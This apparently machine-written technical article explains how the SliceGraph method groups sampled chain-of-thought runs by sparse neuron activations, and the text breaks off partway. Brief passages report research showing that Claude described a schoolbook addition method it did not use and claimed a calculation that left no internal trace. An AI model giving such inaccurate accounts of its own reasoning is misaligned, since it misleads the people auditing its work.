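# Do chain-of-thought runs that reach the same answer share one internal route? Evidence from sparse activation analysis

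## Sampled reasoning runs and four meanings of "the same route"

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text. Given a mathematics question, it usually writes out some working and then an answer. Because it chooses its words partly at random, a second attempt at the same question produces different working, though often the same answer. Matching answers cannot show whether the two attempts took the same route inside the network.

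In *SliceGraph*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether runs that reach the same answer share one internal route. They sampled 64 attempts per problem from several open-weight models and grouped the correct ones by which neurons were most active. They report that about three in four pairs of correct attempts with the same answer fall into different groups. How to interpret this result depends on what counts as a route and on how language models produce text.

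### Sampling and voting

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a list of 151,936 tokens, according to the configuration file on Hugging Face. At each step the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token on the list, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

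The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The number $T$ is the temperature, and lowering it makes the likeliest tokens even more likely. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.7$ they have about 0.64 and 0.36, so two attempts that reach this point with identical text will still choose different tokens 46% of the time. At $T = 0$ the program always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

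Chen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and a "top-p" of 0.9, which limits the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. A run is one sampled text together with its final answer. Their runs averaged 10,208 tokens, so two runs are very unlikely to match word for word, even if the top candidates for the next token are only occasionally about equally likely.

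The written working in a run is its chain of thought. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, illustrate the idea with a car park that holds three cars when two more arrive: the model writes that there are three already, that two more make 3 + 2 = 5, and only then gives the answer. Their own contribution was to sample many chains and take a majority vote. If the runs end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the vote returns the commonest one:

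$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

This formula does not include the reasoning, so two runs that end in 210 count equally even if their reasoning was unrelated or one of them reached 210 by luck through faulty reasoning.

Voting improves accuracy considerably. With 40 chains, Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. In a more recent test on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, single runs of Qwen3-4B-Thinking were right 74.6% of the time on average, and a vote among 64 runs was right on 86.7% of the problems (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*).

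Wang and colleagues justify counting answers by appealing to the ordinary experience that people trust a result more when several different ways of thinking lead to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a statistical argument that does not mention different ways of thinking. If each independent run is right with a probability above one half, the probability that the majority vote is right approaches 1 as the number of runs grows. Even a 30% chance per run can be enough when the wrong answers are scattered.

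Each run is a fresh draw from the same model and prompt, so the runs are independent in the sense this argument needs. But the argument uses the probability of a right answer on a single problem, which limits what agreement can show. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time over a whole benchmark. If its chance is 60% on every problem, voting raises its accuracy towards 100%. If it always solves six problems in ten and always makes the same mistake on each of the other four, voting leaves its accuracy at 60%, and the runs agree unanimously on each wrong answer. Qwen3-4B-Thinking falls somewhere between these cases. Its 86.7% amounts to 52 of 60 AIME problems, so on the other eight the 64 votes produced a wrong winner or a tie. Treating fifty matching votes as fifty confirmations assumes that the runs would not all go wrong together, and that assumption is easier to defend if they reached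 the answer by different methods.

### Inside the model

At each token position, Qwen3-4B passes a list of 2,560 numbers through its 36 layers in sequence. Researchers call this list the residual stream, an idea that Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so later layers work on the sum of earlier layers' outputs.

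A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions: when the next token should be the product of 10 and 21, attention can fetch the 10 and the 21 from further up the text. The feed-forward part, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), then works on each position separately. Most current models, Qwen3 among them, use a gated version of it, which *Prox* (2026) writes as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(xW_{\text{up}} \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

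Here $x$ is the input from the residual stream, the three $W$s are tables of learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. SiLU pushes strongly negative numbers almost to zero and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged, so it acts as a gate. The outer bracket holds one number for each neuron, called its activation. Qwen3-4B has 9,728 neurons per layer, about 350,000 in all. Each neuron has its own fixed direction in the residual stream, and its activation sets how much of that direction the layer adds.

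For any one token, most of these neurons contribute little. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) examines a small model in which hardly any activations were exactly zero. Yet zeroing the smallest half of them raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 13.97 to 14.02, and zeroing the smallest 80% raised it to 14.96. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, found similar tolerance across the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and more of it in larger models. Which neurons are strongly active changes with the input, so a list of the most active ones compactly describes what the MLPs are doing at a given point, although it loses some information and leaves out attention.

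Single neurons are also hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a place or a step in arithmetic.

### One sum, several routes

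Suppose a model must add the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The total is 210. Imagine three correct runs:

- The pairing run writes 1 + 20 = 21, 2 + 19 = 21 and so on, counts ten pairs, and multiplies 10 × 21.
- The formula run quotes $n(n+1)/2$, puts in $n = 20$, and works out 20 × 21 / 2.
- The prose run explains, with hardly a symbol, that the smallest number and the largest always make twenty-one together and that there are ten such couples.

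"The same route" can mean the same wording. No two of these runs are worded identically, but the pairing run and the formula run are more similar to each other than to the prose run, because both are mostly equations.

"The same route" can also mean the same strategy, the solution method that a reader would name. In this sense, the pairing run and the prose run share a route, and the formula run takes a different one. This grouping depends on how finely the reader distinguishes methods. A mathematician might count all three runs as one method, because the formula is the pairing argument worked out once for every $n$.

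In a third sense, two runs take the same route if they have the same activation footprint, meaning that the same neurons or sparse autoencoder features are among the most active in both. Chen and colleagues compare runs at this level in *SliceGraph*. The footprint can't be seen in a run's written text. The pairing run's footprint will resemble the prose run's if the active neurons respond mainly to the idea of pairing, and the formula run's if they respond mainly to digits and equals signs.

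The last meaning is same mechanism, where the same internal parts and connections cause the output. A footprint does not establish this, because a neuron can be active without affecting the answer. The usual test is to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. An experimenter could test the sum in the same way, by changing the internal representation of 21 to 22 and checking whether the answer becomes 220. If it stays at 210, the model may be recalling a familiar total. All three runs might then share one mechanism for the answer, even though the working before it differs.

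The strategy a model describes can differ from the mechanism it uses. Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 by parallel paths, with one estimating the sum and another determining its last digit. When a user asks how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

Which meaning matters depends on what someone wants to know. For a vote among runs to count as independent confirmation, the runs should differ in strategy or mechanism enough that one error would not affect them all. Runs that paraphrase the same pairing argument add little confirmation beyond the first.

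Auditing depends on the model's mechanism. A person who checks the working in one run and approves the model on that basis assumes that the working reflects the computation and that other runs compute in the same way. Even the first assumption can fail. Anthropic describes Claude claiming to have calculated the cosine of a large number when the researchers could find no trace of the calculation inside the model.

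People who sample many solutions to find a new proof or to use as training material mostly want varied strategies, so a footprint helps them only to the extent that it tracks strategy. Chen and colleagues propose *SliceGraph* for auditing the diversity of routes and detecting when a model has collapsed onto a few. They also warn that using it to select runs could suppress rare but correct routes.

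### Where two runs can first differ

All the runs in such a study start from the same prompt and use the same fixed weights. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a standard transformer, the internal state at a position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. Two runs therefore begin with identical activations and identical probabilities for the first new token. Their activations stay identical until sampling gives them different tokens, so any difference inside the model is caused by differences in the sampled tokens.

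Two runs therefore don't differ by a hidden choice of method before their texts diverge. Just before the formula run writes its $n$ and the pairing run writes its 1, both could be in exactly the same state, with some probability on each continuation, and the random draw determines which one is written.

Real hardware departs slightly from this. Computers round their numbers, so the order of a long addition affects the last digits of the result, and on a busy server that order can change with the number of requests in progress. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports a test in which a large Qwen3 model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Fixing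 the order of the additions made all 1,000 identical. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes software that also makes runs repeatable at temperatures above 0, by fixing the seed of the random draws as well.

Rounding has visible effects mainly when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the leading candidates on one hardware set-up were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Changing a single token can change all the text that follows. When Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched between two 16-bit number formats, between 49% and 100% of prompts gave a different greedy output, depending on the model and benchmark. Until a token changes, though, the two computations differ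 only by rounding error. At a temperature of 0.7, random sampling will usually make two runs diverge long before rounding does.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two different texts almost surely leave a transformer in different internal states, given ordinary random initial weights and training by gradient descent. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts that produced the same state. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas actual models store rounded ones, a caveat that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats. Rounding aside, two runs whose texts have diverged never return to exactly the same state, even if both end with the same sentence. Their states can come close again, but how close has to be measured.

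Runs that reach the same answer differ internally as soon as their texts differ, so an internal difference alone does not show that they took separate routes. The differences must also be large and sort the runs into groups, and those groups must reflect more than the different wording.

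## Turning a run into sets of active neurons

SliceGraph represents a run's internal activity as a series of sets of neurons, one for each 256-token stretch of text, or slice. For each slice, the recording software lists the most active neurons and discards the other activations. Two slices count as similar if their lists overlap. Everything the study reports about routes therefore depends on how these neurons are chosen.

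### From activations to keys

For a single neuron at one token, the gated MLP formula combines a gate value $g$ with an "up" value $u$:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\cdot u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

SliceGraph scores the neuron by the positive part of this product, $a = \max(0, h)$. With a gate value of 3 and an up value of 2, SiLU gives about 2.86 and the score is about 5.7. With a gate value of −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, so the neuron is nearly off. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) showed that suppressing large positive gate values made trained models perform worse.

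A gate value of 3 with an up value of −2 gives an activation of −5.7, which SliceGraph scores as zero. The activation is as strong as in the first example, but the neuron is subtracting its direction from the residual stream instead of adding it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that strong activations can have either sign, and that the sign is partly a convention. Reversing the signs of both a neuron's up weights and its output weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, yet SliceGraph would then record the neuron in exactly the cases it now leaves out. The weights are the same in every run, so the rule treats all runs alike, but it discards half of each neuron's range for something unrelated to the model's reasoning.

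The software then reduces the scores in four steps:

1. At each token, it keeps the 2,000 neurons with the highest scores in the whole model.
2. It groups the tokens into rows of 32 and adds up each neuron's scores within the row.
3. It keeps the 500 neurons with the largest totals in each row.
4. It merges eight consecutive rows into one slice of 256 tokens.

In Qwen3-4B, the first step keeps 0.6% of all neurons and a finished row contains 0.14%. The first step has no quota for each layer, so if activations are generally larger in some layers than in others, those layers will fill more of the 2,000 places.

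Adding up scores over a row favours neurons that stay active. A neuron that scores 1 at all 32 tokens totals 32, while one that scores 10 at three tokens and 0 at the rest totals 30. A neuron that narrowly misses the top 2,000 at every token totals 0. *NEX* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, also kept the top 2,000 per token but did not cut each row's set to 500. Its set for a row contains every neuron recorded at any of the 32 tokens, so it keeps neurons that are active only briefly, which SliceGraph can drop.

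The fourth step aggregates the eight rows, but the SliceGraph paper's description of the pipeline does not specify the rule or the size of the resulting set. If the step takes the union, a slice can have from 500 keys, when all eight rows have the same ones, to 4,000, when no two rows share any. If it adds up the scores again and repeats the cut, every slice has 500 keys.

One of their robustness tests suggests that the sets vary in size, as they would under a union. They replaced their measure of similarity with two others, cosine and overlap. If the sets were all the same size, the three measures would rank pairs of slices by the number of shared keys, so they should select the same nearest neighbours and produce the same groups. But the results differed slightly. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, one of the three main models, the share of problems whose correct runs split into several groups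 was 89.3% with the original measure, 88.1% with cosine and 87.7% with overlap. How the software breaks ties could also contribute to these differences.

Each entry in a set is an activation key, which identifies a neuron by its layer and its position in that layer. The software combines these into one number by multiplying the layer by 65,536 and adding the position, so neuron 1,234 in layer 20 becomes 1,311,954. A key has meaning only within one model, because the neuron with the same key in another model has different weights and probably a different role. SliceGraph therefore compares runs only with other runs of the same model on the same problem.

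The scores determine which neurons enter a set but are not stored in it, which saves space. Saving every MLP activation of Qwen3-4B for a run of average length, at two bytes each, would take about 7 gigabytes, or roughly 460 gigabytes for the 64 runs on one problem. The row sets for the same run take about 640 kilobytes at four bytes per key. Dropping the scores also prevents a few neurons with very large activations from dominating every comparison. The drawback is that the neuron ranked 500th in a row counts fully and the one ranked 501st does not count at all, even if their totals are almost equal.

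### Comparing two sets

SliceGraph measures the similarity of two slices by the Jaccard similarity of their key sets $A$ and $B$, the number of keys in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two slices have 500 keys each and share 300. Each has 200 keys of its own, so the union contains 300 + 200 + 200 = 700 keys and the similarity is 300/700, or about 0.43. The similarity falls faster than the proportion of shared keys, so two slices that share half their keys, 250 of 500, have a similarity of only 0.33.

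Whether 0.43 is high depends on how similar unrelated slices are. Two sets of 500 drawn at random from 350,000 neurons would share fewer than one key on average, but real slices are not random draws. If 250 neurons were strongly active in almost any mathematical text, two otherwise unrelated slices would still reach 0.33, and 0.43 would mean only about 50 more shared keys. SliceGraph mostly avoids this problem by ranking similarities and linking each slice to the slices most like it, so neurons that are active in almost every slice affect all the candidates similarly.

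Unequal set sizes also limit Jaccard similarity. If one slice has 1,000 keys and another has 3,000, their similarity cannot exceed 0.33, even when the larger set contains every key in the smaller. Under a union, a slice in which the model moves between several kinds of step would have a larger set than one in which it repeats a single kind, so Jaccard similarity would partly measure how varied the activity was within each slice.

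### Two other recordings

Other researchers have recorded runs in ways that would change which of them look alike. Neuron Agreement Decoding, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* as a way of choosing among sampled runs, scores a neuron by its contribution to the token the model actually emitted. The last step in a language model multiplies the residual stream by a table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token on the list. If $w_i$ is the direction that neuron $i$ adds to the stream and $e_y$ is the row of the table for the emitted token $y$, the neuron's contribution is

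$$f_i = (e_y \cdot w_i)\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)$$

As printed, this formula includes the gate but omits the up value. If the software implements it this way, a neuron with an up value near zero can score high while adding almost nothing to the stream, and a neuron with a negative up value can be counted as supporting a token it made less likely.

At each token, the method takes the 64 highest-scoring neurons in every layer and keeps the top 500 of those. Each layer supplies at most 64 neurons, so the 500 come from at least eight layers. The method then combines the neurons kept at every token into one set for the run, and compares runs by the Jaccard similarity of their sets.

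Neuron Agreement Decoding is more directly sensitive to wording than SliceGraph. At the point where two runs first choose different tokens, such as "ten" and "10", their internal states are still identical, so SliceGraph gives their neurons the same scores. Neuron Agreement Decoding gives them different scores because it scores each neuron by its support for the token that its run chose.

Neuron Agreement Decoding also measures only direct effects on the next token. In the sum from 1 to 20, a neuron in an early layer might help represent the product 10 × 21, which later layers turn into 210. If the neuron's own direction doesn't raise the next token's score, Neuron Agreement Decoding will probably miss it, but SliceGraph can record it if it is active enough.

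A union over the whole run discards order and tends to grow with the run's length. It cannot distinguish a run that tries algebra and then checks cases from one that checks cases first, if both use the same neurons. SliceGraph keeps its slices in order, so in principle it can. But the larger union keeps neurons that a small limit would remove. When Chen and colleagues limited the set for a whole run to its top 2,000 neurons, set size distinguished correct from incorrect runs less clearly than it did without a limit. They suggest that a small limit keeps the main contributors but loses finer detail, a concern that also applies to SliceGraph's limit of 500 neurons per row.

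In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) record whole modules, the larger components of the network, rather than identifying active neurons. A model writes one solution to each problem by greedy decoding. The researchers then feed the finished text back through the model in a single pass. This reproduces the original activations apart from rounding and lets them calculate gradients, which measure how much a small change in the weights would alter a chosen quantity.

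For each module $m$ they store three numbers. Two describe the typical size of its activations over all the reasoning tokens: the mean absolute value $a_m$, and the root mean square, which gives more weight to large values. The third is an importance score,

$$\iota_m = a_m \cdot \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_m} L \rVert}{\lVert \theta_m \rVert + \epsilon}$$

where $\theta_m$ are the module's weights, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $L$ is the model's average surprise at the text it wrote. A module gets a high importance score if it is strongly active and small changes to its weights would noticeably alter how well the model predicts that text.

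The paper does not list the modules. If they were one attention block and one MLP in each of 36 layers, the signature of a whole solution would be 216 numbers. It could reflect a shift of activity from MLPs to attention, or from early layers to late ones, which SliceGraph's keys would capture only in part or not at all. But it can't show which neurons were responsible. In a module with two neurons, activations of 4 and 0 have the same mean and root mean square as activations of 0 and 4, while the two key sets would not overlap if each contained only the more active neuron.

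The averages also remove all information about order within the solution. Goudarzi and colleagues use them to group solutions to different problems by method, and caution that the importance scores are features for clustering, not causal explanations. They recorded one greedy solution per prompt, so their data do not show how repeated samples of the same prompt differ.

### What the key sets omit

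SliceGraph records only MLP neurons, not attention. When a run multiplies 10 by 21, attention may bring the 21 from the previous line or from a summary several hundred tokens earlier. The same MLP neurons could handle the product in both cases, and the key sets would then match even though the model used different parts of its text. Some differences in attention will still appear indirectly, because attention changes the residual stream that the MLPs receive.

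A neuron can also be important without being highly active, because its effect depends on the length of the direction it adds as well as on its activation. An activation of 4 with a direction of length 1 moves the stream by 4 units, while an activation of 2 with a direction of length 3 moves it by 6. SliceGraph ranks the first neuron higher. *WINA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studies which parts of a model can be skipped to save computing time, reports that selecting by activation size alone causes large approximation errors. *Attribution-based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, by researchers at the University of Pittsburgh, goes further and concludes that selection by size does not work on modern models and should be replaced by an estimate of each neuron's effect on the output.

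These results seem to conflict with Szatkowski and colleagues' finding that modern models tolerate the removal of many weak activations. The difference may partly come from how much is removed and how much error a researcher will accept. Neither finding supports treating the top 0.6% of neurons as a full account of the computation. Even zeroing the smallest 80% of activations, as in the small model described earlier, leaves 20% of the neurons in place.

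The sets don't record how strongly each neuron was active. Within a row, the most active neuron and the 500th have equal weight. Between runs, a neuron counts as a perfect match even if it is barely above the cut in one and ten times stronger in the other. The sets also don't record order within a slice, so counting ten pairs and then computing 21 would give the same set as doing the two steps in reverse, if the same neurons were active.

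Many neurons respond to more than one thing, so a single shared key is weak evidence of shared computation. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to use GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The explanations matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority. The same neuron might therefore be active in one run for a geometric idea and in another for a turn of phrase. Several hundred shared keys are less likely to be a coincidence, although they could still reflect similar vocabulary.

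Finally, the sets do not show whether a neuron affected the answer. They treat a neuron that is active while the model writes "let me check that again" the same as one that helps compute the product. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on this point in *NEX*, which assumes that total activation is a faithful proxy for a neuron's contribution. They divided recorded neurons into those that a model reused after first activating them in an exploratory passage and those that it mostly did not. They then copied each group's weights from a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B into the ordinary instruction-following version. Accuracy rose by 7.77 percentage points on average with the reused neurons and fell by 0.13 with the others. Some highly active neurons clearly matter to performance, but both groups came from the same kind of recording, so appearing in it does not establish that a neuron matters.

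### What a 256-token window blurs

The median run has 7,578 tokens, or about 30 slices. That is enough to distinguish the beginning of a long solution from its middle and end, but a single slice can contain a lot of reasoning. The whole pairing run for the sum from 1 to 20 would fit in one slice, so SliceGraph would represent it as a single set of active neurons and would not capture the order of its steps.

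*NEX* gives an idea of how quickly the activity can change. Chen and colleagues divided runs into passages where the model explores ideas and passages where it carries them out, based on the rate at which new neurons appeared. Two annotators labelled 2,858 of these passages from the text, and the automatic division matched their labels for 89.6%. The shortest passage the method allows is two rows, or 64 tokens. A SliceGraph slice could therefore contain four passages of this length, merging an abandoned idea, its replacement and the start of a calculation into one set.

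Short events are the easiest to miss. Choosing to factorise an expression instead of trying every case may take ten tokens, about 4% of a slice. If that choice changes the next 2,000 tokens, its effects will show up in several slices, but it may leave little trace if both methods soon lead to the same equation, especially since the row totals already give more weight to neurons that stay active.

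The window also has fixed boundaries. Suppose two runs contain the same long passage with the same neurons active, but one run has 128 extra tokens before it. Each slice in the passage shares only four of its eight rows with the best match in the other run. In the extreme case where a slice is the union of its rows and no two rows have a key in common, the two slices share 2,000 of 6,000 distinct keys, so identical reasoning gets a similarity of 0.33. Real rows have many keys in common, so the loss should be smaller, but a longer introduction can still make two runs look less alike than they are.

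Shorter windows would reduce this blurring but would make each set depend more on individual words. A 32-token row might contain only an equation in one run and only a sentence about it in the other. Over 256 tokens, both runs are more likely to include some of each, so their sets depend less on where the symbols and the prose fall.

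## Grouping runs into route families

SliceGraph handles each cell separately, a cell being all 64 runs of one model on one problem. It turns the cell's sets of active neurons into groups of runs in five steps:

1. It links slices that have similar key sets.
2. It divides the linked slices into blocks.
3. It reduces each run to the set of blocks it visits.
4. It scores how similar two runs are by the blocks they share, giving rare blocks more weight.
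5. It clusters the correct runs into route families, which the paper calls process families.

Incorrect runs help to determine the blocks and their weights, but the final clustering leaves them out.

### Linking similar slices

The algorithm treats every slice in the cell as a node in a graph, a network of points with links between some of them. It computes the Jaccard similarity of each pair of slices and finds every slice's six nearest neighbours, meaning the six slices with the most similar key sets. If $N_6(i)$ stands for the six nearest neighbours of slice $i$, the algorithm links slices $i$ and $j$ only when

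$$j \in N_6(i) \quad\text{and}\quad i \in N_6(j).$$

This produces a mutual nearest-neighbour graph. An unusual slice has six nearest neighbours even if nothing resembles it closely, but those neighbours usually have six closer matches of their own, so no link forms. *Clustering with UMAP* (2021) cites earlier work showing that mutual links indicate similarity more strongly than one-sided ones and reduce the problem of hubs, nodes that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *Optimal construction of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters* (2009) recommends the mutual graph for finding the single most significant cluster, but reports no substantial difference from the one-sided version for finding many clusters at once, which is closer to what SliceGraph does.

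At the average run length, 64 runs yield about 2,550 slices and 3.3 million pairs. Each slice can have at most six links, so the graph has at most about 7,700 links. Chen and colleagues also cap the graph at 2,600 slices. When there are more, they take a sample spread across runs and positions. The average cell is close to the cap, so the sampling probably affects many of the problems with long solutions. Sampling left 430 of the 61,052 runs without any slices, and the study dropped them.

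The limit of six also means that a link depends on what else is in the cell. Suppose 63 runs all open with the same reasoning, but small differences in wording sort the opening slices into nine sets of seven, with a similarity of 0.52 within a set and 0.50 between sets. Each slice's six nearest neighbours are then the other members of its own set, so the graph shows nine separate groups where a reader would see one shared opening. Real similarities vary more smoothly, so some links would normally cross between sets, but the rule doesn't guarantee this.

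Rare passages tend to separate from common ones for a related reason. According to *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007), mutual graphs connect points within regions of similar density but do not connect dense regions to sparse ones. A passage that appears in almost every run produces a dense region. A variant that appears in only four runs may closely resemble that passage, and yet each copy may be linked only to the other three.

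### Blocks and bridges

Next, the algorithm looks for biconnected components, which are groups of slices that stay connected when any one member is removed. Suppose there are six slices, with links that form a triangle of A, B and C, another triangle of D, E and F, and a single link from C to D. Removing any one slice from a triangle leaves the other two connected, but removing C from the full set leaves no path from A to D. The two triangles are therefore separate components.

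The link between C and D is a bridge. NetworkX, the Python library Chen and colleagues use for this step, counts a linked pair as a component by convention. Each link belongs to exactly one component, but a slice can belong to several. For example, C belongs to both its triangle and the bridge.

Chen and colleagues kept only blocks, which are components of at least three slices. This reduced the average number of components per cell from 575.2 to 49.5. When they also kept bridges, the average number of route families rose from 4.66 to 11.27, and the families differed more in the length of their runs. They took this as a sign of over-fragmentation.

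Requiring a second path prevents one accidental link from merging two groups, but two accidental links can still merge them. For example, if B also had a link to E, all six slices would form one block. The members of a block also don't all have to resemble each other. Ten slices in a ring, each linked only to the slices on either side, form a valid block even if slices on opposite sides have few neurons in common.

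The rest of the analysis uses only slices inside the blocks. For one competition problem that Chen and colleagues plot, the blocks contain 273 slices from 64 runs, or about four slices per run. These runs are compared on an average of about 1,100 tokens each.

### Can one run make its own block?

Chen and colleagues describe the links as capturing similarity across runs, but they state no rule against linking two slices of the same run. Without such a rule, these links would probably be common, since neighbouring passages of a solution tend to deal with the same quantities. A run that checks one calculation four times could produce four slices with nearly identical key sets. Those slices would be among each other's nearest neighbours and could form a block containing slices from no other run.

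People who analyse time series routinely guard against this. *Nonlinear Methods for Analyzing Pose in Behavioral Research* (2026) explains that moments close together in time almost always look alike because change is gradual, so counting them as matches exaggerates how often a system returns to an earlier state. The usual remedy is a Theiler window, which excludes neighbours too close in time. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, use one on measurements from neural networks, including the activation of a single neuron, and note that the correlation can persist even between stretches that don't overlap. SliceGraph's slices don't overlap either, but that alone would not prevent the problem.

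Banning all links within a run would make private blocks impossible. Every link would have to connect two different runs, so the rarest block would contain two runs and at least four slices, two from each. Rare blocks would still exist, and they have a large effect on the comparison of runs.

### Reducing a run to a set

For each run $r$, the algorithm forms the set $S_r$ of all blocks that contain at least one of the run's slices. Chen and colleagues discard repeated visits so that the families reflect which blocks a run visits, not how long it stays in each.

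The set omits order, even though SliceGraph recorded the slices in sequence. If one run solves a problem by one method and checks it by a second, and another run does the reverse, their sets are identical when the same blocks cover the work in both runs. The whole-run sets in Neuron Agreement Decoding have the same limitation.

A run's set of blocks also omits how long the run spends in each block and how often it returns. A block is in the set whether the run spends thirty slices there, visits it once, or abandons an approach there and returns to it five times. A brief false start that falls in a block therefore counts as much as the argument that produced the answer.

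Some of this loss comes from using a similarity graph at all. Donner, Small and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrence-based time series analysis by means of complex network methods*, point out that renumbering the nodes of such a graph changes none of its properties, so the graph doesn't record which state came first. An analysis can restore the order by recording each run's path through the graph. *Global CoT analysis* does this with clusters of written steps, treating each run as a walk from one cluster to the next. Chen and colleagues also study how runs move between blocks, but only after defining the families from the unordered sets.

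### When a rare detour outweighs the main path

To compare two runs, SliceGraph uses a version of Jaccard similarity in which blocks have different weights. If $c_b$ is the share of all the cell's runs that visit block $b$, its weight is

$$\omega_b = \frac{1}{\max(c_b,\,0.01)}$$

and the similarity of runs $r$ and $r'$ is

$$J(r,r') = \frac{\sum_{b \in S_r \cap S_{r'}} \omega_b}{\sum_{b \in S_r \cup S_{r'}} \omega_b}.$$

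A block that every run visits has weight 1, and one that a quarter of the runs visit has weight 4. With 64 runs, a block that only one run visits has the maximum weight, 64. The floor of 0.01 would matter only in a cell with more than 100 runs. The algorithm links two runs if their similarity is at least 0.05.

Rarer blocks get more weight because they help tell runs apart, which a block that every run visits can't do. If only three runs visit a block, that suggests those three have something in common. Search engines give rare words more weight for the same reason. But when only one of two runs visits a rare block, the extra weight makes the two runs count as less similar.

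A hypothetical pair of runs, not taken from the paper, shows how strong this effect is. Both runs visit a block that all 64 runs visit and another that 16 runs visit, so their shared blocks have a total weight of 1 + 4 = 5. Each run also visits two blocks that the other does not. The similarity depends on how many runs visit each of those four unshared blocks:

| Runs visiting each unshared block | Weight of each | Similarity | Linked? |
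|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 64 | 64 | 5/261 ≈ 0.02 | No |
| 2 of 64 | 32 | 5/133 ≈ 0.04 | No |
| 4 of 64 | 16 | 5/69 ≈ 0.07 | Yes |
| 16 of 64 | 4 | 5/21 ≈ 0.24 | Yes |

In every row, the two runs share two blocks and differ in four. The rows vary in how common those differences are among the other runs. The second row also shows that banning links within a run would not keep this pair together, because blocks with two runs are still rare enough to separate them.

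Two runs are not linked when the blocks they don't share weigh more than 19 times as much as the blocks they do. For example, two runs could share three blocks that every run visits and differ only by one private block in one of them. Their similarity would be 3/67, or about 0.045, just too low for a link. If the private block came from an unnecessary double-check, that check would outweigh the whole shared main path.

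The outcome depends heavily on the weighting formula. If all blocks counted equally, the pair in the first row of the table would have a similarity of 2/6, or 0.33. Search engines often use the logarithm of the inverse frequency, which rises much more slowly. In base 2, the weights would be 0 for the universal block, 2 for the block that 16 runs visit and 6 for each private block. The similarity would be 2/26, about 0.08, and the runs would be linked at the same threshold. Chen and colleagues test weights computed from correct runs only, but report no results for equal or logarithmic weights.

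Rare blocks also have the least reliable weights. If a model has a 3% chance of visiting a block on any run, about two of 64 runs will visit it on average, but one or three could easily do so by chance. The block's weight would be 64 if one run visited it, 32 if two did, and 21 if three did.

### Clustering with the Louvain method

A missing link does not by itself put two runs in different families, because both may have links to the same third run. The last step looks at the whole pattern of links among the correct runs and divides them into groups. Its aim is a high modularity, a score that compares the links inside the groups with the number expected by chance:

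$$Q = \sum_{g}\left[\frac{L_g}{m} - \left(\frac{K_g}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

The sum runs over the groups $g$. The total weight of all links in the graph is $m$, and $L_g$ is the weight of the links inside group $g$. $K_g$ is the sum of the total link weights of the runs in the group. The first term is the share of link weight that lies inside the group. The squared term is the share that would lie there if links joined runs at random while each run kept its total link weight.

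The earlier example of two triangles joined by a single link also works here, with the six nodes as runs and a weight of 1 on every link. If each triangle is its own group, six of the seven links are inside groups, a share of 0.86. Random placement would put half of the links inside groups, so the modularity is 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36. If all six runs are in one group, the modularity is 0, because every link is inside that group and would be under random placement too.

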